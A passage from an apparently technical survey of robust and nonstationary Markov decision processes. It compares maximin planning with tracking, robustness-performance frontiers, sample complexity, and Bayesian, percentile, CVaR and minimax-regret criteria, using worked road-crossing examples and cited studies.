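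With a reset interval that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes N, the regret bound grows roughly as (1 + P) N^(3/4), where P is the total drift. The bound on average loss per episode therefore shrinks to zero only if P grows more slowly than N^(1/4), which rules out steady drift. In the experiments, motor power fell gradually and then levelled off, so the total drift was limited.

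The method was also tested on a real radio-controlled car that had to slide into a parking space. From the fourteenth attempt on, the car's maximum throttle declined until it had to park without sliding. After 30 attempts, the agent that reset its data could park, but the one that kept all its data couldn't. The tests show that discarding old data helps when a system changes, but they didn't include a maximin planner.

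*Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* examines why the same total drift can be easy or hard to track. It measures the length of the MDP's path, its curvature (how much the drift speeds up or reverses), and how often the two best actions are nearly tied. The paper includes all three in its bound on how far the optimal values can move, though length alone would be enough, since values change continuously even when the best action switches. Curvature and near-ties matter more for how well an algorithm keeps up.

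Frequent switching needn't do much harm either, since the two roads are almost equally good near a tie. A slow rise from 0.02 to 0.10 changes which road is better only once, yet an outdated choice can end up 3 worse per trip.

The paper's algorithm estimates the three quantities from recent data and uses them to adjust how fast the agent learns. In tests with noisy drift, all three learning methods reached a higher final return with the algorithm than with fixed settings on all four control tasks. On a simulated lunar landing, for example, one method's final return rose from 105 to 263.

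### When to track and when to hedge

Tracking works best when the agent can undo its mistakes, as a traveller can by turning back at a crossing. It also helps if the agent makes the same decision many times, because later trips can make up for a bad one.

For tracking to work, feedback has to arrive before the agent commits. A traveller who decides three steps before the crossing is exposed to three steps of drift, whatever the choice of window. The drift must also be slow compared with the rate at which data arrive. A firm with a thousand crossings a day can follow a change that a firm with one crossing a day would notice only after months.

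Hedging makes more sense when a mistake can't be undone, when the agent gets few observations, or when it can only get them by taking the risk it needs to learn about. Hedging also requires a credible limit on the drift.

A planner can also track the model and hedge against the uncertainty that remains. Suppose recent crossings give an estimate of q = 0.03, and q rises by at most 0.0001 per crossing. The best window is then about 180 crossings. Allowing for two standard deviations of noise and the largest possible bias, q could be as high as 0.064. The short road is worth 6.1 at that rate, so the maximin traveller takes the long road. If q rises by at most 0.00001 per crossing, the best window is about 835 crossings and the upper limit for q falls to 0.046. The short road is then worth at least 7.2, so the maximin traveller takes it.

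## What the guarantee costs in average return

A traveller who estimates q = 0.03 but allows for q = 0.064 takes the long road, which has a return of 7. If the estimate is right, the short road would have returned 8.2 on average, so taking the long road lowers the average return by 1.2. If q is 0.064, it raises the average return by 0.9. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often each case occurs, which the maximin rule does not use.

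### Cost, gain and the average

Let π̂ be the best policy for the nominal model P̂, and π* the maximin policy over the uncertainty set. Then

cost = R(π̂, P̂) − R(π*, P̂)

gain = min R(π*, P) − min R(π̂, P)

with both minima over the set. The cost is the return that the maximin policy gives up if the nominal model is true, and the gain is the improvement in the guarantee. Neither can be negative. On the road with a drift limit of 0.02 per step, the cost is 8.8 − 7 = 1.8 and the gain is 7 − 5.2 = 1.8. The two are equal only by coincidence.

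Adding the two lines and rearranging shows that cost plus gain equals the fall in π̂'s return from the nominal model to its worst case, minus the corresponding fall for π*. The short road's value falls by 3.6 and the long road's doesn't change, so cost and gain add up to 3.6. If the snapshot policy's return falls only a little in its worst case, both the cost and the gain must be small.

The average over what really happens is a separate quantity. Suppose the snapshot policy's worst model occurs with probability p, and the nominal model holds otherwise. The maximin policy then does better on average whenever

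p > cost / (cost + gain)

It may also do better at lower probabilities, because the worst model for π̂ is not necessarily the worst for π*. In the road example, the threshold is 50%.

### The radius as a dial

A planner can control the cost through the radius. The table varies the drift limit on the road, again starting from q = 0.02.

| Drift limit per step | Short road at worst | Maximin choice | Cost | Gain | Break-even probability |
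|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7.9 | short | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.010 | 7.0 | either | 0 or 1.8 | 0 | – |
| 0.011 | 6.8 | long | 1.8 | 0.2 | 91% |
| 0.020 | 5.2 | long | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 0.050 | −0.2 | long | 1.8 | 7.2 | 20% |
| 0.160 | −20 | long | 1.8 | 27 | 6% |

At a radius below 0.01, the guarantee doesn't lower average return. Just above 0.01, it lowers average return by the full 1.8, while the gain in worst-case return is still close to zero. Maximin is therefore hardest to justify when the radius is only just large enough to change the decision. Similarly, running the earlier machine slowly instead of fast at an L1 radius of 0.1 lowers return under the nominal model by 0.76 and raises worst-case return by only 0.24. With a radius below about 0.07, both planners would run it fast.

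*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) proves a limit on the loss in long-run average reward per step. The best guaranteed average is at most σH₀ below the best nominal average, where σ is the largest uncertainty radius in total variation distance and H₀ is the nominal bias span. The bias span is roughly how much more total reward an agent collects by starting in the best state instead of the worst. With H₀ = 10 and σ = 0.01, the maximin policy gives up at most 0.1 per step under the nominal model. Some nominally optimal policy also comes within σH₀ of the best guarantee, so a planner who can tolerate an error of that size can skip the robust calculation.

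The result assumes that, under every policy and model, the agent ends up moving among the same group of states wherever it started. This excludes a traveller who may end up either safely across or in the river. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, show that the guarantee can change abruptly without this assumption. Suppose an agent gets no reward in its current state, but at each step has probability 0.01 of moving to a state where it gets a reward of 1 per step forever. Its long-run average reward is 1. If the radius is below 0.01, the guaranteed average stays at 1 because the agent still leaves eventually. At a radius of 0.01, the adversary can block the exit, and the guaranteed average drops to 0.

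### The robustness-performance frontier

Changing the radius of the uncertainty set changes the guarantee. Another approach keeps the set fixed and treats nominal and worst-case return as separate objectives. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, presented this approach as the first attempt to deal with the excessive caution of worst-case analysis in robust MDPs.

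Write N(π) for a policy's nominal return and W(π) for its worst-case return. A policy is on the frontier if no other policy with the same W has a higher N. A planner can look for such policies with a weighted objective,

maximise λ N(π) + (1 − λ) W(π)

where λ = 1 gives the snapshot policy and λ = 0 the maximin policy. Alternatively, the planner can set a floor f:

maximise N(π) subject to W(π) ≥ f

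In the road example with a drift limit of 0.02, a traveller who takes the short road with probability x has a nominal return of N = 7 + 1.8x and a worst-case return of W = 7 − 1.8x. Maximising the weighted objective gives the short road for any λ above ½ and the long road for any λ below ½. If W must instead be at least 6, the best choice is to take the short road with probability 5/9, which gives a nominal return of 8. A floor is easier to explain than a weight, since a firm may know the lowest expected return it can survive on. But this floor holds only before the road is randomly chosen, because a traveller who is then sent down the short road has a worst-case return of 5.2.

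Xu and Mannor compute the whole frontier when only the rewards are uncertain, so nobody has to choose λ in advance. Their method for discounted problems describes a policy by its state-action frequencies x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The return is then a plain sum,

Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a)

and the frequencies that some policy can produce are exactly the solutions of a set of linear constraints. If each state's possible rewards form a region with flat faces, linear programming duality replaces the adversary's minimisation with more linear constraints. The result is one linear program whose objective depends on λ.

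The algorithm starts at λ = 0 with a maximin policy, choosing the one with the highest nominal return if there are several. As λ rises, the same corner of the feasible region stays optimal until a neighbouring corner gives a better value. The algorithm then moves to that corner, records the new policy, and continues to λ = 1. The number of corners can grow exponentially in theory, but Xu and Mannor report that the method works well in practice.

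When the rewards are uncertain, giving the nominal return a weight of λ and the worst-case return a weight of 1 − λ is equivalent to shrinking the uncertainty set around the nominal rewards to a fraction 1 − λ of its size and then taking the worst case. This is because the return is linear in the rewards. The same holds in the road example, where the return is linear in q. A weight of ½ halves the allowed rise in q from 0.06 to 0.03, which gives a limit of q = 0.05, where the two roads tie.

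In Xu and Mannor's example, the owner of a machine decides at each stage whether to keep running it or pay to replace it. Running costs rise with wear, and so does the uncertainty about them. Compared with the nominal policy, the maximin policy raises the expected cost by about 12%, from 16.79 to 18.76, and lowers the worst-case cost by about 12%, from 29.28 to 25.68.

They also tested each policy on the frontier with 300 random draws of the running costs. The draws were centred on the nominal values, so the maximin policy should cost about 12% more on average. Policies near the nominal end had the lowest average cost but did worse on measures that heavily penalised large costs.

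### Uncertain transitions make the frontier hard

If the transition probabilities are uncertain, the best compromise may require memory. In another of Xu and Mannor's examples, an agent starts on one of two paths with equal probability. The upper path leads straight to a reward of 10 in the nominal model, but to a junction in the worst model. The lower path always leads to the junction, where the agent can take a certain reward of 5 or gamble. The gamble yields 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst one.

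| Choice at the junction | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| always accept 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| always gamble | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| accept 5 after the upper path, gamble after the lower | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

With equal weights, the last policy is best. Under the nominal model, the agent can't reach the junction by the upper path, so its choice after that path doesn't affect the nominal return, and it should consider only the worst case. After the lower path, both models matter, and gambling gives the higher sum. The right action at the junction therefore depends on how the agent got there, even though the state is the same. An ordinary Bellman equation assigns one value to the junction, so solving it can't produce this policy.

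Grand-Clément notes that even with two fully specified transition models, maximising the equally weighted sum of the two returns is NP-hard. Maximising the lower of the two returns is also NP-hard. If the models differ only in their rewards, the weighted problem is easy because it is an ordinary MDP with averaged rewards.

With a rectangular set, reducing the radius is a practical substitute because robust value iteration still works on the smaller set. But weights and radii are no longer equivalent over several steps, so the resulting policy may lie below the frontier.

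Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, add the best case as a third objective. They give each transition probability an interval and search for deterministic policies that no other policy beats on the worst, average and best case together. The number of such policies can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and their exact algorithm may have to examine nearly every policy, so they also propose a faster search that starts from the best policy for each objective and changes one action at a time. In tests on a server farm that could switch off idle machines, this search nearly always matched or beat every policy that a general-purpose evolutionary algorithm found, and it took at most a third of the time.

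Their "average case" is the return in a model with averaged probabilities, which can differ from the average return over the possible models. Suppose a traveller must pass two crossings with the same failure rate, which is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. In the averaged model the rate is 0.25, so the chance of passing both is about 56%. The average chance over the two possible models is 62.5%, because the chance is 100% in one and 25% in the other.

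### Maximin policies that waste return

Some maximin policies give up return without improving the guarantee. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément's notes, an agent is in a room with two exits and doesn't know which one is locked. The left exit leads to a prize of 1 and the right exit to a prize of 4, and each failed attempt halves the value of any later prize.

| Order of attempts | Return if left is open | Return if right is open | Guarantee |
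|---|---|---|---|
| left, left, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| left, right | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| right, left | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| right every time | 0 | 4 | 0 |

No policy can guarantee more than 1, because 1 is the most the agent can earn if the left exit is open. Under the maximin criterion, trying the locked left exit a second time is therefore as good as moving on to the right one. The second attempt halves the return if the right exit is open, but the guarantee stays at 1.

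One policy Pareto dominates another if it does at least as well in every model and better in at least one. Grand-Clément proves that no policy can beat a maximin policy in every model, and that at least one maximin policy is not dominated. He proves the second claim by choosing the maximin policy with the highest total return across the models, which no policy can dominate. Other maximin policies can be dominated, such as the one that tries the left exit twice.

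Breaking ties by nominal return is simpler and puts the chosen policy on the robustness-performance frontier. For an sa-rectangular set, a planner can solve the robust Bellman equation, keep the actions that attain the maximum in each state, and solve the nominal MDP using only those actions. Every policy built from them has the same guarantee. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, develop a related tie-breaker for s-rectangular sets. Their policies also do as well as possible when the adversary is not fully hostile. They prove that such policies always exist, and their algorithm takes only slightly more computation than robust value iteration.

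Exact ties are rare when the model comes from data, but a planner can consider every action whose worst-case value is within a small margin τ of the best. The guarantee then falls by at most τ/(1 − γ), by the contraction argument for the robust Bellman equation. At γ = 0.9, a margin of 0.05 lowers it by at most 0.5. Keeping the guarantee above a chosen floor this way takes little computation, but it may miss better policies that give up a lot of worst-case value in one state and none elsewhere.

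Policies can also tie under the nominal model yet have different guarantees. Suppose the nominal model assumes that the right-hand exit is the one that works. Trying that exit every time is optimal for this model but guarantees nothing. Trying the right-hand exit and then the left is also optimal for it, and guarantees a return of 0.5.

Even with tie-breaking, the guarantee can reduce average return. If the right exit is the nominal guess, the best maximin policy's return under the nominal model is 2 lower than the nominally optimal policy's, while its guarantee is 0.5 higher.

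### Measured costs and gains

Wang and Atia's September 2026 study measures the trade-off in long-run average reward. They built three problems, each with three to six states and one decision between a risky action and a more dependable one. In the simplest, the agent ends up permanently in a state that gives a reward of either 1 or 0 per step. The safe action reaches the state with reward 1 with probability 0.4, while the risky action's probability can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, with a nominal value of 0.5.

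| Problem | Controller | Average reward, nominal model | Average reward, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary leakage | nominal | 1.5 | −2 |
| Boundary leakage | robust | 1 | 0 |
| Periodic | nominal | 0 | −1 |
| Periodic | robust | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Safe or risky | nominal | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Safe or risky | robust | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The robust controllers' average return was lower by 0.5, 0.075 and 0.1 under the nominal model and higher by 2, 0.925 and 0.3 in the worst case. More computation didn't help the nominal planner, because the risky action it converged to was the right answer for its own model.

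Wang and Atia describe the problems as designed stress tests, so the results show how favourable the trade can be, but not how often it is favourable. The uncertainty sets are also very wide. In the first two problems, the risky action's chance of a good outcome can be anything from 0 to 1. If the uncertain probabilities were spread evenly over their ranges, the nominal controller would have the higher average return in all three problems.

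The boundary-leakage problem also depends on the infinite horizon. The dependable action leads to a permanent reward of 1 with probability u³ per attempt, where u can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The long-run average is 1 for every u above zero, but at u = 0.01 the agent needs about a million attempts to reach the permanent reward, so an agent with a finite life could average much less than 1.

The next table compares these results with the machine-replacement example and the earlier experiments by Goyal and Grand-Clement, at their largest radius. Only the last column can be compared across rows because the units differ.

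| Problem | Cost | Gain | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Atia, periodic | 0.075 | 0.925 | 7.5% |
| Wang and Atia, boundary leakage | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
| Wang and Atia, safe or risky | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Xu and Mannor, machine | 1.97 | 3.60 | 35% |
| Goyal and Grand-Clement, machine (s-rectangular set) | 2.19 | 1.16 | 65% |
| Goyal and Grand-Clement, patient (factor set) | 7.08 | 0.93 | 88% |

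Maximin appears to give up little average return in the stress tests, but in the two problems modelled on maintenance and medicine it loses more average return than it gains in worst-case return. Part of that loss may come from rectangular sets that combine worst cases too freely. In the bridge experiment, RATS gave up about a third as much average return in the favourable case as it gained in the harmful one. The loss varies widely across these six small problems and one grid, which are too few to establish a typical figure.

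### The cost in data

A robust planner may also need more data than an ordinary one to find a good policy. Researchers usually study this with a simulator of the nominal model, from which they can draw any number of sample transitions for each state and action. They use these samples to estimate the centre of the uncertainty set. The designer fixes the set's radius to represent a gap between the simulator and the real world, so the radius doesn't shrink as samples accumulate.

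To come within ε of the best return, an ordinary planner needs about

SA / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² )

samples for S states and A actions, with rewards between 0 and 1 and leaving out constants and logarithms. With 100 states, five actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 500 million.

The answer for a robust planner depends on the distance that defines the set. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with a total variation radius of σ at every state and action, the requirement is about

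SA / ( (1 − γ)² ε² ) · min( 1/(1 − γ), 1/σ )

The robust planner never needs more samples than the ordinary planner. In the example, both need the same number for σ up to 0.01, and at σ = 0.1 the robust planner needs only 50 million.

The adversary can send a share σ of the probability to the worst state at every step, which limits how much the values of two states can differ. The difference is at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)), or about 9 in the example, compared with up to 100 in the ordinary problem. Because value depends less on which state comes next, errors in the estimated probabilities matter less.

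This makes the comparison less favourable to the robust planner than it looks. An error of 1 is 1% of a range of 100 but 11% of a range of 9. If each planner's error had to be the same percentage of its range, the formulas suggest that the robust planner would need roughly ten times as many samples, not a tenth as many.

With the χ² divergence, which sums the squared differences in probability, each divided by the nominal probability, robustness can require many more samples even at the same ε. Shi and colleagues show that at a radius of about 1 the number of samples required grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which raises the example from 500 million to 50 billion. Much of the increase comes from rare outcomes. Suppose an outcome has a nominal probability of 0.0001. A χ² radius of 1 lets the adversary raise it to about 0.01, and a small error in estimating the nominal probability changes this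 worst-case probability by about fifty times as much. Under total variation, the adversary adds σ to the nominal probability, so the error does not grow.

For KL sets, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, give the tightest bounds so far. The cost depends on the radius δ and on the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, p_min:

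- If δ is below both (1 − γ)² and p_min, a robust planner needs about as many samples as an ordinary one.
- At larger radii it can need many more. With γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.024, the radius that 200 samples gave in the earlier example with five next states, the bounds allow anything from about 2.5 to 170 times the ordinary figure.
- Once δ reaches ln(1/p_min), or about 6.9 here, the adversary can make any possible next state certain. The planner then needs to know only which outcomes are possible, which takes about 1/p_min samples per state and action, whatever the accuracy or the horizon.

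Learning is cheap in the last case because the rule ignores almost everything the data could show.

For long-run average reward under total variation, Yang, Chen and Chi find that robustness can need extra data. An ordinary planner needs about SA · H₀/ε² samples. A robust planner that wants an error well below σH₀ needs about

SA · ( min(H₀, H_σ) + σ H_σ² ) / ε²

where H_σ is the bias span of the robust problem. If both spans are 100 and σ = 0.1, this is eleven times the ordinary figure.

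The two results use different uncertainty sets, which is why this one seems to contradict the one for discounted returns. Shi and colleagues give every state and action the same radius σ, while Yang and colleagues allow some radii to be smaller. If all radii equal σ, the argument about the worst state also limits H_σ to 1/σ, so the extra term can't exceed H_σ. If some actions have a small radius, H_σ can be much larger, and this case is more realistic for a planner whose radii come from data.

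## Regret, percentile and Bayesian criteria

Maximin uses little of what a planner may know about the models in the uncertainty set. Other criteria use more of it, and fall between trusting a single model and planning for the worst case. Some assign probabilities to the models, while minimax regret compares each policy with the best policy for each model.

To compare the criteria, suppose again that the failure rate q will be between 0 and 0.08 when the traveller reaches the crossing. The short road is worth 10 − 60q, which ranges from 5.2 to 10, and the long road is worth 7, so a maximin planner takes the long road.

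### Bad luck and a bad model

The short road can disappoint because the crossing fails even though q is low, or because q is higher than expected. A planner can use the same formula to guard against either risk, but the results are very different.

CVaR at 5% is the average over the worst 5% of cases. Suppose the traveller knows that q = 0.02. The worst 5% of crossings are the 2% that fail, worth −50 each, and another 3% that succeed, worth 10 each. Their average is −14, so a traveller who applies CVaR to outcomes takes the long road, and would do so for any q above 0.0025. A traveller who applies CVaR to models has only one model to consider. The short road is worth 8.8 on average under that model, so this traveller takes it.

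Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) note in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that many reinforcement learning methods based on CVaR guard against chance, a completely different objective from guarding against model error. Unless stated otherwise, the rules below average over chance within each model, as maximin does.

### Averaging over models

A Bayesian planner gives each model P a probability b(P), updates these probabilities with data, and picks the policy with the highest average return:

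choose π to maximise Σ b(P) · R(π, P) over all P in 𝒫

With every q from 0 to 0.08 equally likely, the traveller takes the short road, which is worth 7.6 on average. If the probabilities are right, no other rule gives a higher average.

This rule can also be used to value information. Suppose an inspector can reveal q before the traveller chooses. The traveller would then take the short road only if q is below 0.05. This raises the average return from 7.6 to about 7.94, so the inspection is worth up to 0.34. A maximin traveller would pay nothing for it, because the inspector may report that q is 0.08, and the guaranteed return would then be 7 minus the fee.

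An agent can also plan to learn from its own actions. Suppose a new crossing on the short road has an 80% chance of never failing and a 20% chance of failing half the time. A single trip on the short road is then worth 4 on average, compared with 7 on the long road. But a firm can send travellers by the short road until one falls, then switch to the long road for good. Over four trips, this plan earns an average of 27.5, compared with 28 from always taking the long road. Over five, it earns 36.5, compared with 35. So a firm with five or more trips to make should start with the short road, even though the long road is better for a single trip.

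To find such plans, the planner has to include its beliefs in the state. Two counts are enough to represent these beliefs for one crossing, but an MDP with 100 states and five actions may need 50,000. Even without this growth in the state, the problem is NP-hard for just two models, as noted earlier.

The rule typically fails through misplaced confidence. Suppose the traveller has learned to expect q = 0.02 from 1,000 crossings, and q then rises to 0.10. If the traveller's prior assumes that q never changes, old and new crossings count equally in the estimate. It reaches 0.05 only after about 600 more crossings, each 3 worse than taking the long road.

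### Percentiles over models

Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, propose a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views of the model. The planner chooses a policy π and a number y to

maximise y subject to Prob( R(π, P) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over models, given the data. If all q up to 0.08 are equally likely, then q is below 0.076 with 95% probability. At that confidence level the short road scores 5.44, and the traveller takes the long road. The short road wins only if the traveller is content with less than 62.5% confidence.

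The percentile criterion is attractive, according to *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019), because y is a high-confidence lower bound on the true return. A maximin planner whose set contains the true model with the same confidence also gets such a bound, but usually a lower one. Lobo and colleagues give an example with three outcomes that pay 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Given the data, their average probabilities are about 48%, 48% and 4%. An L1 ball with an 80% chance of containing the true model has a radius of 0.277, which lets the adversary raise the probability of the bad outcome to 18%. The maximin guarantee is then 0.025, while the 80% percentile bound is about 0.15 (0.17 in the paper). The ball is so wide because it has to cover errors in how probability divides between the first two outcomes, even though those errors don't affect the return.

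*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes optimising a percentile as NP-hard in general, but efficiently solvable when the transitions are known and the uncertainty about rewards is Gaussian. Lobo and colleagues therefore optimise a lower bound instead. They replace the minimum in the robust Bellman equation with a percentile of the next-step value across models drawn from the posterior. Value iteration still converges, and their method in effect uses smaller sets than those built from credible regions, whose radius grows with the number of states. It still takes a pessimistic value separately in every state, so it keeps some of the excess caution of rectangular sets.

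A percentile rule ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the percentile are. Suppose q is 0.02 with probability 96%, and with probability 4% the crossing is certain to fail. At 95% confidence the short road scores 8.8, so a traveller following the percentile rule takes it. Its average over the two models is only 6.4, so a traveller maximising the average would avoid it, even though the percentile rule is meant to be more cautious.

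The rule can also penalise hedging. Suppose there are two such crossings, at most one of which is certain to fail, and each scores 8.8 on its own. The chance that one of the two is certain to fail is 8%, which is above the 5% limit, so tossing a coin to choose between them scores the average of 8.8 and −50, or −20.6.

### CVaR and its link to robust MDPs

CVaR over models avoids both problems by averaging over the worst share λ of models. In the example with a 4% chance of certain failure, the 5% CVaR of the short road is about −38. If all q up to 0.08 are equally likely, the short road's 5% CVaR is 5.32. In that case, the traveller takes the long road for any λ below 75%. The rule is the Bayesian average at λ = 1 and approaches maximin as λ approaches 0.

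CVaR at level λ can also be defined as the lowest average under any probabilities that are at most 1/λ times the original ones. When the probabilities are over models, maximizing CVaR is therefore one of the intermediate rules that Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow.

When the probabilities are over outcomes within one known model, the same formula lets us treat fear of bad luck as fear of a bad model. At q = 0.02 and λ = 0.05, the adversary can raise the failure rate to 0.4. The short road is then worth 10 − 60 × 0.4 = −14, which equals the CVaR of outcomes found earlier. A traveller who knows q but fears bad luck therefore makes the same choice as a maximin traveller who thinks q could be as high as 0.4.

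Grand-Clément extends this to whole MDPs. A planner who applies CVaR at every step, to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, is solving an sa-rectangular robust MDP with the sets

𝒫ₛₐ = { p : p(s′) ≤ P̂(s′ | s, a)/λ for every s′ }

Robust value iteration therefore works. In the same way, a KL ball of radius ln(1/λ) corresponds to entropic value at risk at level λ, a more conservative risk measure than CVaR. The radius of 0.024 from the earlier example with 200 samples corresponds to λ of about 0.98, which is very mild risk aversion at each step.

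CVaR of the total return limits the adversary over the whole path instead of at each step, so the set isn't rectangular and the worst probabilities can depend on the past. Suppose a traveller must pass two crossings, each with q = 0.02, to earn 10, and loses 50 if either fails. The 5% CVaR of the total return is −37.5, while CVaR applied step by step gives −28.4. A single crossing with the same overall chance of failure would score −37.5 under both methods. The step-by-step score thus depends on when the traveller learns the outcome as well as on how likely each outcome is, which makes a given λ hard to interpret.

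### An adversary over beliefs

A planner may have only partial information about how likely each model is. In a distributionally robust MDP, the adversary picks the worst distribution from a plausible set of distributions over models. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) describes this set using nested regions, each with its own confidence level.

Suppose the traveller is sure that q is at most 0.08 and at least 50% sure that it is at most 0.04. The worst distribution puts half the weight on 0.04 and half on 0.08, which gives an average q of 0.06. The short road is then worth 6.4, so the traveller takes the long road. If the traveller is instead at least 80% sure that q is at most 0.04, the worst average is 0.048. The short road is then worth at least 7.12, so the traveller takes it.

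In the first case, the traveller could have solved an ordinary robust problem with q between 0 and 0.06. Xu and Mannor show that this reduction to a single uncertainty set works in general, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time under mild conditions. In Grand-Clément's version, nature independently draws a new model at every step, which the agent doesn't see. Only the average transition probabilities then affect the return, and the set of possible averages is s-rectangular.

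This assumption also causes the rule's main weakness, which is that it treats persistent uncertainty as noise that is redrawn at each step. In the earlier example of two crossings with the same unknown rate, the average model gives the wrong chance of passing both, and the planner assigns no value to learning the rate. The set of plausible distributions can also fail to reflect disagreement between estimates. Suppose the set contains the distributions within a Wasserstein distance of 0.02 of the available estimates. Two estimates of 0.02 and 0.06 then give the same set, from 0.02 to 0.06, as two estimates of 0.04.

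### Minimax regret

Minimax regret needs no probabilities. Let R*(P) be the best possible return if P is the true model. The rule is to

choose π to minimise max [ R*(P) − R(π, P) ] over all P in 𝒫

Suppose the traveller takes the short road with probability x. If q = 0, the short road earns 3 more than the long one, so the regret is 3(1 − x). If q = 0.08, the long road earns 1.8 more, so the regret is 1.8x. The worst case is always at one of these two ends of the range, so the maximum regret is smallest when the two regrets are equal. This happens at x = 0.625, where the regret is 1.125. A traveller who can't randomise takes the short road, because its worst regret is 1.8, compared with 3 for the long road.

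The case for minimax regret is that its choice doesn't depend on a model in which every option does about equally badly. Suppose a flood is also possible, which would make the short road worth −49 and the long road −50. Maximin now takes the short road, because it is slightly less bad in a flood. The minimax regret choice doesn't change, because neither road has a regret of more than 1 in a flood.

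The table compares the rules for q between 0 and 0.08, without the flood. The rules that need probabilities use equal ones.

| Rule | Score of short road | Score of long road | Choice | Highest inspection fee worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | 7.6 | 7 | short | 0.34 |
| 95% percentile | 5.44 | 7 | long | 0 |
| 5% CVaR | 5.32 | 7 | long | 0 |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 1.8 | 3 | short with probability 0.625 | 1.125 |
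| Maximin | 5.2 | 7 | long | 0 |

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that minimising regret is NP-hard for a finite list of models, even if the policy must be deterministic and memoryless. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula, and build models in which some policy has zero regret exactly when such values exist. Roughly, the policy's choice in each state can set the value of one variable, and each model can represent one clause. A memoryless policy must then use the same values for every clause.

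*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) uses a Bellman equation for regret. For a fixed model, the regret in a state is the loss from the current action plus the expected regret from the states that action leads to. The paper's dynamic programming method is exact if the uncertainties are independent and approximate if they are linked.

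Lutz and colleagues also consider cases where the true model becomes known just before the agent starts, but the planner can prepare only a few policies. A rescue team, for example, can rehearse only a limited number of routes. In their tests, most of the benefit came from preparing a second policy, which often reduced regret to nearly zero. The traveller can eliminate regret with two policies and an inspection.

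### Why one rule learns and the other doesn't

Mueller and colleagues compare worst-case value with worst-case regret in an investment problem. An asset's return in each period is Gaussian, with known standard deviation σ and an unknown mean x that is constant over time and lies in a given range. In each period the agent invests an amount U, and its utility from a return Y is 1 − exp(−θUY), where θ measures risk aversion. If the agent knew x, it would always invest x/(θσ²).

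The maximin policy, which has the highest worst-case value, invests x₀/(θσ²) in every period, where x₀ is the mean in the range closest to zero. No policy does better when x₀ is the true mean, and this policy does at least as well under every other mean in the range as it does under x₀. It therefore ignores the data. If the range includes zero, the agent never invests, even after years of high returns. A tie-breaking rule can't help, because no other amount is optimal at x₀, so a policy that ever departs from this amount has a lower worst-case value.

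Regret changes the answer because the agent is compared with someone who knows x. The regret of one period is

exp(−x²/2σ²) · [ exp( (θσ²U − x)²/2σ² ) − 1 ]

which is zero only at the right amount. The rest of the argument has three steps:

1. A simple policy invests as if the average return so far, limited to the allowed range, were the true mean. Its expected squared error after t periods is at most σ²/t, so its regret in the next period is at most a constant divided by t. Over T periods, this adds up to at most a constant times 1 + ln T.
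2. By definition, the minimax regret policy has no higher worst-case regret than this simple policy.
3. Each period in which the agent's investment is wrong by more than some fixed amount adds at least a fixed regret. The expected number of such periods can therefore grow only as fast as ln T, so their share of all periods shrinks to zero.

The minimax regret policy must therefore learn x, whatever its value. Maximin policies can also use data. When a prize is always behind the same unknown door, the maximin policy uses what it has observed to return to that door. In the investment problem, learning has no value to a maximin agent because a single mean determines the guarantee, and one constant action is best for that mean.

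Learning the mean return is harmful if the mean later changes. Mueller and colleagues numerically optimised a policy for worst-case regret and tested it as described earlier, with the mean return switching from high to low. Like the policy trained on a fixed mean, it failed to adapt. It could have given more weight to recent returns, but optimisation did little to encourage this because the mean never changed in the problem used.

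Their remedy is to train under what they call stationary ambiguity, meaning that the agent's uncertainty doesn't systematically shrink over time. They tested this on hedging, trading a stock to offset the payout of an option. They trained one policy with a volatility drawn once per run, and a second with a 1% chance of a new volatility each day. In ordinary simulated runs, the policies had almost identical risk scores (lower is better), with 10.31 for the first and 10.33 for the second when volatility stayed fixed, and 10.19 and 10.15 when it could change. In the sudden change that most favoured the second policy, the first scored 16.42 and the second 14.94. In the case that most favoured the first, they scored 5.42 and 5.93.

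On prices of S&P 100 stocks from 2016 to 2025, the two policies performed similarly for four of ten types of option, and the one trained on changing volatility had lower risk for the other six. Both policies gave extra weight to large losses, so this isn't a test of the plain Bayesian average. The results suggest that a prior which allows for change can prevent much of the overconfidence with little loss of performance. They also show that overconfidence can go undetected in average test scores, since the two policies differed little in ordinary runs.

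### Objections to regret and to priors

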